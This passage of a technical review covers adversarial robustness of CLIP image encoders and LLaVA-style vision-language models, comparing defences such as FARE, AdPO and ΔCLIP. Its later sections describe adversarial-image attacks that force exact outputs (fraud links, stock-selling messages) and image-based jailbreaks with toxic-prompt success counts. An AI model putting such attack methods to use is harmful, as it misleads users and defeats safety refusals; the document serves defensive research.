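- Use as many pairs as possible. With 100,000 instead of a million, the regularised version fell to 53.7% on clean images and 31.8% under AutoAttack.
- Keep the text encoder frozen. Training it as well lowered robust accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9%.

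### Class trees and subspaces

A photograph of a wolf is also a photograph of a canine and of a mammal. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, found that encoders trained with TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE were poor at recognising such broader classes under attack. Perturbations aimed at the broader class also often changed the prediction for the narrow one. Their method trains on every level of a class tree at once. Level 0 holds the ordinary classes and level L the broadest, and $p^l$ is the probability of the correct class at level l. The attack solves

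$$\max_{\delta}\ -\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left(1-\frac{l}{L+1}\right)\log p^l ,$$

and training lowers the same sum. With L = 5, the wolf's own class has a weight of 1, the level above it 0.83 and the top level 0.17. For a broader class, the method compares the text with an average of the batch's images that belong to it.

The probabilities depend on distances in hyperbolic space, which suits trees because it has more and more room towards its edge. In a ball of radius 1, two points at distance η from the centre and at an angle θ to each other are separated by

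$$d=\operatorname{acosh}\!\left(1+\frac{4\eta^2(1-\cos\theta)}{(1-\eta^2)^2}\right).$$

At right angles, this is about 1.7 for η = 0.5 and 5.2 for η = 0.9. The method places broad classes near the centre and narrow ones near the edge, where they can lie far apart. Dong and colleagues prove that the margin between classes can grow without limit there, whereas an ordinary Euclidean classifier's margin can't. The proof establishes what the geometry permits, but not how large a margin the trained encoder has or how much an attacker must change the pixels to cross it.

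On ViT-B/32 at 1/255, the tree method averaged 62.1% on clean images and 44.3% under 20-step PGD, compared with 59.7% and 37.9% for FARE. The claimed 6.4-point gain in robustness is the difference between the two PGD averages. These averages include ImageNet, which both methods trained on, though only the tree method used its labels. Over the other 14 datasets, the gain is 5.6 points. Under AutoAttack, the average over all 15 datasets was 42.7% for the tree method and 37.2% for FARE.

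Dong and colleagues also trained with five different trees over the same classes, which adds text without adding images. Clean accuracy rose by 0.35 points and robust accuracy by 1.05. These gains are small and show only the benefit of using more trees. The comparison with FARE involves several other differences, including the geometry, the use of labels and this method's training of the text encoder's last layer.

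AoS, a 2025 method, aligns subspaces instead of single embeddings. A subspace contains all the weighted sums of a set of vectors, so it can represent many versions of an image or sentence together. In Dong and colleagues' test, AoS reached 61.7% on clean images and 43.9% under PGD, both within half a point of the single-tree method. They report that AoS needs ten times as many image augmentations and fifty times as many text augmentations as that method.

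### How much of the gain comes from text

The strength of the FARE baseline varies so much between these tests that it can change the conclusion. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* and the paper by Dong and colleagues both fine-tune ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 1/255, and both test on the same nine datasets of ordinary full-size photographs, among others. The original CLIP averages 64.0% on the clean images from these nine datasets in both papers. The table gives averages over the nine datasets, calculated from the published scores. The first test used ten PGD steps and the second used 20.

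| Method | Test | Clean (%) | PGD, 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | 53.5 | 35.7 |
| TeCoA | Dong and colleagues | 49.3 | 35.7 |
| FARE | *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | 62.3 | 23.2 |
| FARE | Dong and colleagues | 58.5 | 35.3 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | 59.1 | 41.3 |
| AoS | Dong and colleagues | 60.0 | 40.4 |
| Class tree | Dong and colleagues | 60.4 | 40.7 |

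The two tests' results agree on TeCoA's robustness but differ by 12 points on FARE's. AdvFLYP leads FARE by 18 points in its own test, but would lead the stronger FARE encoder by only about six. The weaker FARE encoder also kept more clean accuracy, as one would expect if adversarial training had changed it less. SAFT's published 17-point lead over FARE has a similar weakness, since it was measured with both encoders trained on TinyImageNet and vanished when both were trained on ImageNet.

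Larger budgets reduce the advantage further. When Dong and colleagues trained and tested at 4/255, their method scored 38.8% on clean images and 14.7% under AutoAttack, where it led FARE by only 1.3 points. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoder of the same size had reached 48.6% and 21.9% in 2024. The two groups used different lists of datasets, but their FARE encoders score almost the same at 1/255, so Dong and colleagues' FARE baseline at 4/255 was probably badly tuned. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* is fairer to FARE and TeCoA because it trained both at 4/255 with ten PGD steps. None of the four main comparisons includes LORE, which improved on FARE without any text.

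On this evidence, rich text probably makes a zero-shot classifier more robust, by two or three points at 4/255 and perhaps five or six at 1/255. Short class names don't explain the gain, because TeCoA is no more robust than a well-trained FARE and has much lower clean accuracy. The 1/255 estimate also includes the effects of web images and hyperbolic geometry, so it is an upper limit on what the text contributes.

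The case for unsupervised training is stronger when the encoder will be used in a VLM. FARE's attack searches for any large change in the embedding, including changes that no caption would reveal but that a language model might still respond to. In LLaVA, QT-AFT's captions brought no clear benefit. At 4/255, QT-AFT scored 39.2 on COCO captioning and FARE scored 42.1, while the two were within half a point on VQAv2.

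## Replacing the encoder in a finished vision-language model

A developer can make a working VLM more robust by replacing only its image encoder with one such as FARE, which keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the original ones. The swap takes little work once a robust encoder exists, but a mismatch in the details can ruin the model without causing an error message.

### Making the swap

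1. Find out exactly which encoder the VLM contains, including its checkpoint, its image resolution and the layer whose output goes to the projection layer.
2. Choose a robust encoder fine-tuned from that checkpoint at that resolution.
3. Load its weights in place of the old ones. Leave the image preprocessing, the projection layer and the language model unchanged.
4. Run the VLM's usual tasks on clean images and compare the scores with those of the original model.
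5. If the clean scores are acceptable, attack the whole system, computing gradients through the new encoder.

Clean tasks come first because they are cheap and because a failed swap can look like robustness, as LORE-4's scores on PCAM did.

Resolution is easy to get wrong. CLIP has a learned position vector for each patch, so using its weights at a different resolution requires interpolating these vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders at 224 pixels, so Malik and colleagues retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at 336 pixels to match LLaVA-1.5's usual resolution.

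The swap suits VLMs whose encoder stayed frozen during training. A robust version of the public SigLIP 2 would be a poor match for Qwen3-VL, whose encoder changed during joint training. For such models, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest running FARE on the VLM's own encoder after the VLM is fully trained, but they didn't test this. With Qwen3-VL, the loss would probably have to cover every encoder layer that supplies features to the language model.

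### Captions and answers

Schlarmann and colleagues put TeCoA and FARE encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B without any further training and attacked the resulting models with their ensemble. Each cell of the table gives the score on clean images, then the score under attack at 4/255. COCO and Flickr30k scores are CIDEr, and TextVQA and VQAv2 scores are accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 | Average |
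|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 77.5 / 1.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 76.2 / 1.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 / 30.3 | 57.1 / 15.3 | 24.1 / 8.8 | 66.9 / 21.8 | 61.6 / 19.0 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.1 / 17.5 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 71.7 / 23.0 | 71.1 / 20.1 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 48.6 / 19.5 | 20.7 / 9.3 | 63.2 / 31.7 | 55.2 / 24.0 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 61.6 / 22.8 | 27.6 / 10.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 65.0 / 26.3 |

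With the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA averages 76.2 on clean images and 1.0 under attack. Replacing that encoder with FARE-4 lowers the clean average to 65.0 and raises the attacked average to 26.3. TeCoA-4 does worse than FARE-4 on both, averaging 55.2 on clean images and 24.0 under attack.

These averages combine accuracy with CIDEr, which can exceed 100, so captioning has more influence on the result. About 70% of FARE-4's lead over TeCoA-4 on clean inputs comes from the two captioning datasets. On the two question-answering datasets, the encoders are about equally robust, averaging 20.7% for FARE-4 and 20.5% for TeCoA-4 at 4/255. FARE's advantage in question answering is therefore that it reduces clean accuracy less.

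The drop in performance on clean images also depends heavily on the task. With FARE-4, LLaVA loses 8% of its original score on VQAv2, 11% on COCO, 21% on Flickr30k and 26% on TextVQA. With FARE-2, it loses 14% on TextVQA. Adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to small details, such as the shapes of letters, which probably explains the large loss on TextVQA. A developer whose product reads signs or documents should test that ability first.

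A larger language model doesn't recover the performance on clean images that the encoder has lost. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the original CLIP scored 119.1 on clean COCO images, slightly higher than in the 7B model, while FARE-4 scored 101.4, slightly lower. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the 13B model only on clean images because attacking it would have taken too much computation.

Replacing the encoder also worked in OpenFlamingo, though with lower scores. With FARE-4 in place of CLIP, the average score under attack at 4/255 rose from 0.4 to 14.3, and the clean average fell from 53.0 to 47.5. FARE-2 was less robust there than TeCoA-2, scoring 11.9 compared with 13.3.

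### Forcing an exact sentence

The attacks above only make the model's output worse. An attacker who wants to send users to a fraudulent website, or make an assistant call an email program, needs the model to produce a particular string. Schlarmann and colleagues tested attacks with six such strings. When they ran the attack for 10,000 steps at 4/255, it succeeded in all 150 cases with the original CLIP and in none with TeCoA-4 or FARE-4. It succeeded five times with TeCoA-2 and three times with FARE-2, mostly with a message telling users to sell their stocks.

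An attack counted as successful only if the output contained the exact target string, so some failed attacks still made the model's output wrong. In one example, LLaVA with FARE-4 correctly described a clean photograph of a skier in a red jacket, but after the stock-market attack it described a man standing in front of a computer screen.

Later tests found that stealthy attacks of this kind succeed more often at larger perturbation budgets, which limits Schlarmann and colleagues' claim that the swap makes them "no longer possible". Malik and colleagues also ran 10,000 steps, testing three target captions on 25 COCO images each. FARE-4 gave partial resistance at 4/255, but the attacks largely succeeded again at 8/255. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports a similar pattern with 5,000 steps and people judging whether each attack had worked. LLaVA with TeCoA-4 or FARE-4 withstood the attacks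 at 4/255, but success rates were much higher at 16/255.

FARE-4's training covered changes of up to 4/255, so its failure at twice that size isn't surprising. The 2026 test also used 336-pixel images, which give the attacker 2.25 times as many values to change as 224-pixel ones. (It may not have been a pure swap. Malik and colleagues call FARE a plug-and-play baseline, but they also describe the models in their main comparison as having gone through standard LLaVA training.)

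Larger perturbations are easier to see, and Schlarmann and colleagues say that an attentive user could notice even 4/255. But nobody checks for faint noise in the images that a content filter or an autonomous web-browsing assistant processes, so developers of these systems should test at 8/255 and 16/255 even when the encoder was trained only on perturbations up to 4/255.

### Missing objects and science questions

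A less sensitive encoder might also make the model misjudge which objects are in an ordinary photograph. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with POPE's questions about objects. LLaVA's mean F1 score fell from 84.5 with CLIP to 80.8 with FARE-2, 76.3 with FARE-4, 75.9 with TeCoA-2 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4. Malik and colleagues found a similar drop in their own set-up, from 86.4 with CLIP to 77.1 with FARE-4.

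POPE tests for hallucination, in which a model reports objects that aren't there, but its F1 score also falls when a model overlooks objects that are there. In one published example, LLaVA with TeCoA-4 answered "no" when asked about people who were clearly visible. POPE has three parts, which ask about randomly chosen objects, common objects, and absent objects that often appear together with those in the picture. If the language model were filling gaps with guesses from context, scores should fall most on the third part. FARE-4 lost nearly the same amount on each part (8.1, 8.1 and 8.6 points), so the model seems to have become worse at recognising objects in general.

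Accuracy on SQA-I, about 10,000 science questions with images, fell only from 64.5% with CLIP to 62.3% with FARE-4. Schlarmann and colleagues concluded that the swap doesn't degrade reasoning. But the small drop could also mean that many of the questions can be answered without looking closely at the image, since each comes with a written explanation of the concept involved. Running the same questions without the images would show how much of the score depends on the encoder.

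### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak makes a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse. Schlarmann and colleagues used an existing attack to compute adversarial images for LLaVA with each encoder, then combined these images with 40 harmful prompts. The table gives the number of prompts that succeeded.

| Perturbation budget | CLIP | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
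| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

At 16/255, the adversarial image doubled the number of successful prompts with CLIP, from 12 to 24, but added only two with the robust FARE-4 encoder. FARE-4 could not stop the 13 prompts that succeeded with an unmodified image, because they exploit a weakness in the language model.

Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness. With 40 prompts, the gap between 24 and 15 is only about two standard errors. In exact-output tests at 16/255, *Double Visual Defense* found that attackers could often force LLaVA with FARE-4 to produce a chosen sentence, and an attacker with that much control should be able to add more than two jailbreak successes. Although a jailbreak image has to work with many prompts and an exact-output image is made for only one, the jailbreak attack was probably much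 weaker than it could have been.

### Training the encoder through the language model's answers

FARE's loss treats all changes in the embedding alike, whether or not they affect what the language model writes. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) instead used the written output as the training signal. It adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other.

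1. Perturb an unlabelled image x with PGD in the same way as FARE. Call the result z.
2. Ask a VLM what each image shows. Its description of x is the preferred answer $y_w$, and its description of z is the rejected answer $y_l$.
3. Update the image encoder to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The language model's weights stay fixed.

With q for the question, π for the VLM's probability of an answer and $\pi_0$ for the same probability before training, the preference loss is

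$$L_P=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,q)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid z,q)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid z,q)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the value in the brackets becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

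This loss penalises the wrong description of the perturbed image without rewarding the right one, and Liu and colleagues found that it did little for robustness by itself. They therefore added a second loss that trains the model to give the clean image's description when it receives the perturbed image:

$$L_A=-\sum_{t}\log\pi\big(y_w^{t}\mid z,q,y_w^{<t}\big),\qquad L_{\text{AdPO}}=L_P+\lambda L_A .$$

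Here $y_w^t$ is the t-th token of the preferred description, and λ is 1 by default. (Anyone who wants to tune λ will have to experiment, because the paper states in one place that raising it improves robustness and in another that raising it improves clean performance. The formula suggests robustness, since λ weights the term for perturbed images.)

The preference loss also lacks DPO's usual justification. DPO compares two answers to the *same* input, so a term that depends only on the input cancels out. In AdPO the two answers belong to different images, so that term doesn't cancel. The two losses may also work against each other late in training. Once the encoder is robust, the VLM describes the perturbed image correctly, and $L_P$ then lowers the probability of a correct description while $L_A$ raises it. AdPO may still work, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

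Backpropagating through a 7-billion-parameter language model would take a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues trained the encoder in a small VLM with a 450-million-parameter language model. The PGD steps use only the encoder, which reduces the compute further. They then moved the finished encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo without changing anything else. The table compares it with FARE in LLaVA, again with clean scores before scores at 4/255. The averages for AdPO are calculated from the published scores.

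| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-2 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.1 / 17.5 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 71.7 / 23.0 | 71.1 / 20.1 |
| AdPO-2 | 114.3 / 40.7 | 73.8 / 18.1 | 32.2 / 10.2 | 71.9 / 23.1 | 73.1 / 23.0 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 61.6 / 22.8 | 27.6 / 10.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 65.0 / 26.3 |
| AdPO-4 | 109.2 / 47.8 | 65.7 / 24.1 | 30.0 / 10.1 | 70.0 / 32.4 | 68.7 / 28.6 |

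AdPO-4 improves on FARE-4 by 3.7 points on clean images and 2.3 under attack. Most of the gain is in captioning, which is close to the task the encoder was trained on. Under attack, the differences in question answering are two points or less, too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 500 images.

Some of AdPO's robustness figures are hard to explain. In OpenFlamingo, AdPO-2 did better than AdPO-4 on all four tasks under attack, even at 4/255, although AdPO-4 was trained on larger perturbations. The scores for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE are almost identical to those Schlarmann and colleagues published, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them and ran their own attack on only some of the encoders. If that attack was weaker than Schlarmann and colleagues' ensemble of attacks, the table overstates AdPO's gain.

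Malik and colleagues provide a partial check by attacking both encoders with their own ensemble on COCO and VQAv2. AdPO again did better than FARE-4, but they describe the two as "similarly limited" at 4/255 and 8/255, and they blame the requirement that a replacement encoder stay compatible with CLIP's embeddings. AdPO doesn't explicitly penalize departures from those embeddings, but its encoder still has to work with a projection layer and a language model trained on them.

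## Adversarial pretraining, and building a vision-language model on a robust encoder

A developer willing to train a new VLM doesn't need an encoder that stays compatible with CLIP, and can use one trained on adversarial images throughout pretraining. VLMs built this way are far more robust than VLMs with a swapped encoder, but their encoders were also trained on thousands of times more adversarial data, so the source of the gain is disputed.

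### Adversarial training on billions of images

The approach goes back to AdvXL, which Zeyu Wang and colleagues presented in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) describes how AdvXL's largest encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, were trained in two stages. They were first trained adversarially on web images, with CLIP's frozen text encoder turning the captions into targets, and then fine-tuned adversarially on ImageNet. The aim was a robust ImageNet classifier, and nobody had yet tried these encoders in a VLM.

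Two of AdvXL's developers then worked on *Double Visual Defense*, which trains a robust CLIP from scratch and leaves out the ImageNet stage. The resulting encoder, ΔCLIP, learns from CLIP's own contrastive loss on perturbed images:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L_{\text{CLIP}}\big(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_N+\delta_N;\ t_1,\dots,t_N\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the caption of image $x_i$. AdvFLYP uses much the same loss, but it fine-tunes a finished CLIP on one million pairs, whereas ΔCLIP processed 5.76 billion images. They came from DataComp-1B, a public collection of web images, with the original captions and machine-written ones mixed in equal parts. The text encoder learned from clean data beforehand and stayed frozen. Training also included a captioning loss, which had helped both clean and robust accuracy in early experiments.

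Adversarial training at this scale is affordable only because most of it uses small images and weak attacks.

| Stage | Image width (pixels) | Patches | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 64 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 256 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 576 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

If we count k + 1 encoder passes for k PGD steps and assume that the computation per pass is proportional to the number of patches, the whole schedule takes about a ninth of the computation needed to train on 5.76 billion images at the final settings. That is still about 260 times the computation of FARE's fine-tuning, without counting ΔCLIP's larger network. The run took about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips.

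### What ΔCLIP gains

The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent, on clean images and then under the first two attacks of AutoAttack at 4/255. The last column is the average over nine datasets unrelated to ImageNet, calculated from the published scores.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.6 / 0.0 | 72.7 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA-4, ViT-L/14 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 47.8 / 23.3 |
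| FARE-4, ViT-L/14 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 56.6 / 23.8 |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14, 336 pixels | 74.8 / 60.0 | 73.0 / 56.3 |

ΔCLIP matches the original CLIP on clean images from the nine datasets and more than doubles FARE-4's accuracy under attack. The most striking result is on Stanford Cars, where accuracy under attack is 88.0% for ΔCLIP and 12.7% for FARE-4. Some of that difference has nothing to do with robustness, since ΔCLIP recognises 91.7% of the clean car photographs and FARE-4 63.8%. An ordinary CLIP trained on LAION-400M gets 89.6%, compared with about 78% for OpenAI's, so web data seem to matter a great deal for cars. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, however, ΔCLIP's accuracy drops from 37.8% to 5.0% under attack, below FARE-4's 11.1%.

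*Double Visual Defense* attributes the weakness of TeCoA and FARE to overfitting on ImageNet. The table fits that explanation, since TeCoA-4 nearly matches ΔCLIP on clean ImageNet images but is 25 points worse on other datasets. But ΔCLIP is also a larger network, uses a higher resolution and finished training at 8/255, so the comparison doesn't show how much the data contributed.

LLaVA built on ΔCLIP scored 120.1 on clean COCO captions, compared with 121.7 for LLaVA with the original CLIP. Under the ensemble of attacks at 4/255, it scored 100.1, while LLaVA with FARE-4 scored 52.8. It also kept the ability to read text in images, which FARE-4 damages. On clean TextVQA questions, it scored 45.1%, compared with 46.1% for LLaVA with the original CLIP at 336 pixels and 27.1% for LLaVA with FARE-4.

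### A quick test of whether an encoder will suit a VLM

Building a VLM on each candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues propose first running a test that takes less, which checks whether a single matrix can map the robust encoder's embeddings to CLIP's without losing the robustness.

1. Run ImageNet photographs through the robust encoder $\phi_r$ and through the original CLIP image encoder $\phi_c$.
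2. Train a matrix W, and nothing else, to make $W\phi_r(x)$ match $\phi_c(x)$. The main text of their 2026 paper measures the match by cosine similarity, while the algorithm in its appendix uses squared distance, as *Robust-LLaVA* did.
3. Use $W\phi_r(x)$ as a zero-shot classifier with CLIP's text embeddings.
4. Attack this classifier with ten-step PGD at 1/255 and measure its accuracy on several datasets.

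AdvXL's two encoders kept most of their robustness after this translation. Four encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse. In the 2025 version of the test, Malik and colleagues found that two of these, a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101, had robust accuracy below 60% on every dataset.

The claim that the alignment test predicts performance in a VLM rests on three encoders. The two AdvXL encoders passed and worked well in LLaVA, and the ViT-B/16 failed and worked badly. ConvNeXt-L, a larger network trained only on ImageNet, would have been more informative, but it appears only in the alignment test. The published results don't cover FARE or the encoders that eventually did best. The test also compares one vector per image under a weak attack, while LLaVA uses hundreds of patch tokens. The test is a reasonable way to discard bad candidates, but an encoder that passes still needs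 a full test in a VLM.

### Eight encoders in LLaVA

Malik and colleagues then built LLaVA-1.5-7B on each encoder in LLaVA's usual two stages. They first trained a new projection layer on image–caption pairs, then trained that layer and the language model on instructions with answers. They trained the language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

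Each cell below gives the clean score, then the score under the ensemble attack at 8/255. Caption scores are the average CIDEr on COCO and Flickr30k. OKVQA questions require outside knowledge as well as the image.

| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions | OKVQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | none | 100.3 / 1.1 | 56.3 / 0.0 | 42.9 / 0.0 |
| FARE-4 | ImageNet | 87.6 / 13.0 | 52.4 / 8.1 | 31.0 / 5.7 |
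| Sim-CLIP-4 | ImageNet | 85.6 / 11.2 | 53.0 / 12.8 | 24.9 / 4.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.3 / 7.3 | 45.0 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 1.2 |
| AdvXL-H | web, then ImageNet | 82.9 / 32.9 | 51.2 / 23.0 | 21.0 / 8.1 |
| AdvXL-G | web, then ImageNet | 85.7 / 34.4 | 52.0 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 9.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web | 96.1 / 41.6 | 53.8 / 26.6 | 39.0 / 16.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | web | 100.0 / 44.2 | 54.9 / 26.9 | 42.3 / 17.8 |

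AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE-4 by 28.5 points on captioning under attack and by 8.5 points without an attack. Both are ViT-L/14 networks, so network size can't explain the gap. Going from the L to the H version adds only 2.7 points under attack. Across four question-answering datasets, AdvXLCLIP-L averages 25.9% under attack, compared with 14.2% for FARE-4.

It is unclear exactly which checkpoints the names AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H refer to. Malik and colleagues describe these encoders as AdvXL after its first stage, without the ImageNet fine-tuning, and say the weights are public, but ΔCLIP also fits that description apart from the name. AdvXLCLIP-H and ΔCLIP also have similar clean LLaVA scores on COCO (122.7 and 120.1), though this doesn't show that they are the same model. Anyone reproducing the result would need to get the exact checkpoint from the paper's code or its authors.

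The identity of AdvXLCLIP-H also affects how to interpret the table. If AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H differ only in the ImageNet stage, then that stage halved the clean TextVQA score, from 42.3% to 21.0%, and made the VLM less robust. This is plausible, because classifying images into a thousand object categories rarely requires recognizing letters. If AdvXLCLIP-H is ΔCLIP, the two encoders also differ in resolution and training budget, so the table can't isolate the effect of the ImageNet stage.

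Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale *multimodal* adversarial pretraining is the critical factor, and that scale with images alone isn't enough. Their evidence for the second claim is the ViT-B/16, a small network trained on a small dataset. No encoder in the comparison had large-scale adversarial pretraining without text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of scale.

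A VLM can combine the features of several encoders, but adding ordinary CLIP to a robust encoder to recover fine detail can remove most of the robustness, because an attacker only has to corrupt the weaker encoder. When Malik and colleagues added CLIP to AdvXL-G, the clean COCO score rose from 110.4 to 125.9, but the score under a single attack at 8/255 fell from 75.6 to 10.9.

LLaVA was also more sensitive to fog and low contrast with a robust encoder, even when nobody had attacked the photographs. As fog went from the mildest to the most severe of five levels, LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L lost 61% of its COCO score, compared with 14% with the original CLIP. As contrast fell, it lost 95% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31% with the original CLIP. FARE-4 had similar trouble with both. Low contrast shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, and adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore small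 differences, so this weakness may be hard to avoid. A system for outdoor cameras should be tested in fog and low contrast.

A more robust encoder isn't necessarily a better surrogate for attackers. In Malik and colleagues' transfer test at 8/255, adversarial COCO images made on FARE-4 reduced the score of LLaVA with CLIP from 126.5 to 44.9. Images made on the adversarially pretrained AdvXL-G, which is much more robust, reduced it only to 113.8. FARE-4 started from CLIP's weights and AdvXL-G didn't, so being related to the target seems to matter more here than being robust.

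### Adversarial training of the whole VLM

The second stage of LLaVA's training can use perturbed images too. Malik and colleagues computed each perturbation with three PGD steps at 4/255 to make the correct answer less likely. They then trained the projection layer and the language model to give the correct answer, keeping the image encoder frozen.

With the original CLIP, this made the model worse in every respect. The average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, clean question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and both scores under the ensemble attack were zero. *Double Visual Defense* reports a "completely crashed model" from a similar attempt.

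The probable reason is that the language model can't recover information the encoder has lost. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bus until CLIP gives them the same embedding. The language model then receives identical inputs that call for different captions, and no change to its weights can make both answers right. The best it can do is ignore the image and produce a caption common in the training data. It then does the same on clean images, which would explain why the clean scores collapse. A robust encoder keeps the two embeddings distinct, so the language model can still learn from the perturbed images.

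With AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training raised the caption score under the ensemble attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. The caption gain is small given that the tests used 500 images per dataset, and simply using the larger AdvXLCLIP-H gave a slightly higher score. The question-answering gain is more convincing because accuracy improved on all four datasets. Malik and colleagues report that the clean caption score fell four points to 92.1. But their scores for the two datasets, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8, so the true loss may be about seven points.

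They also tried updating the encoder during this stage, and the caption score under the ensemble attack fell to 35.1, lower than with no adversarial training of the VLM at all. The damage grew with the strength of the test:

| Caption score under attack | Encoder frozen | Encoder updated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attack, 4/255 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 1.8 |
| Single attack, 8/255 | 65.3 | 59.3 | 6.0 |
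| Ensemble, 8/255 | 43.5 | 35.1 | 8.4 |

This pattern suggests that the encoder adapted to the weak three-step attacks of the tuning stage and lost some of the broader robustness it had learned from far more images. Clean scores also rose slightly, as expected if the encoder was returning to useful but fragile features.

*Double Visual Defense* did update the encoder, at a twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the model, and still reports gains. In the table, ΔLLaVA had ordinary instruction tuning and Δ²LLaVA had adversarial tuning at the budget shown.

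| Model | COCO clean | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA, 4/255 | 116.6 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA, 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 52.4 |

So updating the encoder isn't always harmful. The low learning rate probably protected it, and the 8/255 version also trained on stronger, five-step attacks. There was no run with a frozen encoder, which might have done better. Until someone makes that comparison, freezing the encoder is the safer choice, and it takes less compute.

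Adversarial tuning helped most against attacks that try to make the model output an exact sentence. At 16/255, such attacks succeeded in 65.0% of trials on LLaVA with FARE-4 and in 3.3% (two of 60) on Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255. ΔCLIP without adversarial tuning was also vulnerable at 16/255. The perturbations needed against Δ²LLaVA were easier to see, and some appeared to contain parts of the target sentence as written text, so the attack had started to work by giving the model words to read.

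### Toxic output

Malik and colleagues tested jailbreaks with about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, each combined with an adversarial image. The table gives the number of responses that an automatic classifier labelled toxic.

| Encoder or model | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE-4 | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
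| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarially tuned | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At a perturbation size of 16/255, every robust encoder more than halves the number of toxic responses, and adversarial pretraining improves only slightly on FARE-4. The advantage of AdvXLCLIP-L is clearest at 128/255, where the perturbation is plainly visible and FARE-4 does worse than the original CLIP.

Small differences in this table mean little. A budget of 64/255 permits every perturbation that 16/255 does, so a perfect attack would do at least as well with the larger budget, yet CLIP's count of toxic responses falls by 70. The attack's success evidently varies for other reasons, and by more than the gap of 10 to 21 between the last two rows. The table also has no count for unmodified images, so some of the roughly 200 toxic responses that remain may come from the prompts alone.

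### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

The encoders that don't have to stay compatible with CLIP are much more robust, as Malik and colleagues would expect from the limit they see on the robustness of FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdPO. But the more robust encoders also differ from FARE in training data, compute and possibly how the VLM was trained around them.

The last of these is the easiest to dismiss. Besides the LoRA versions above, Malik and colleagues fine-tuned the entire language model in some versions of LLaVA. With FARE-4, this raised the clean COCO score from 108.7 to 117.3, so the language model had apparently adapted to FARE's embeddings. But the score under the ensemble attack at 8/255 rose only from 17.9 to 18.0, so retraining the language model didn't make up for the encoder's weak robustness.

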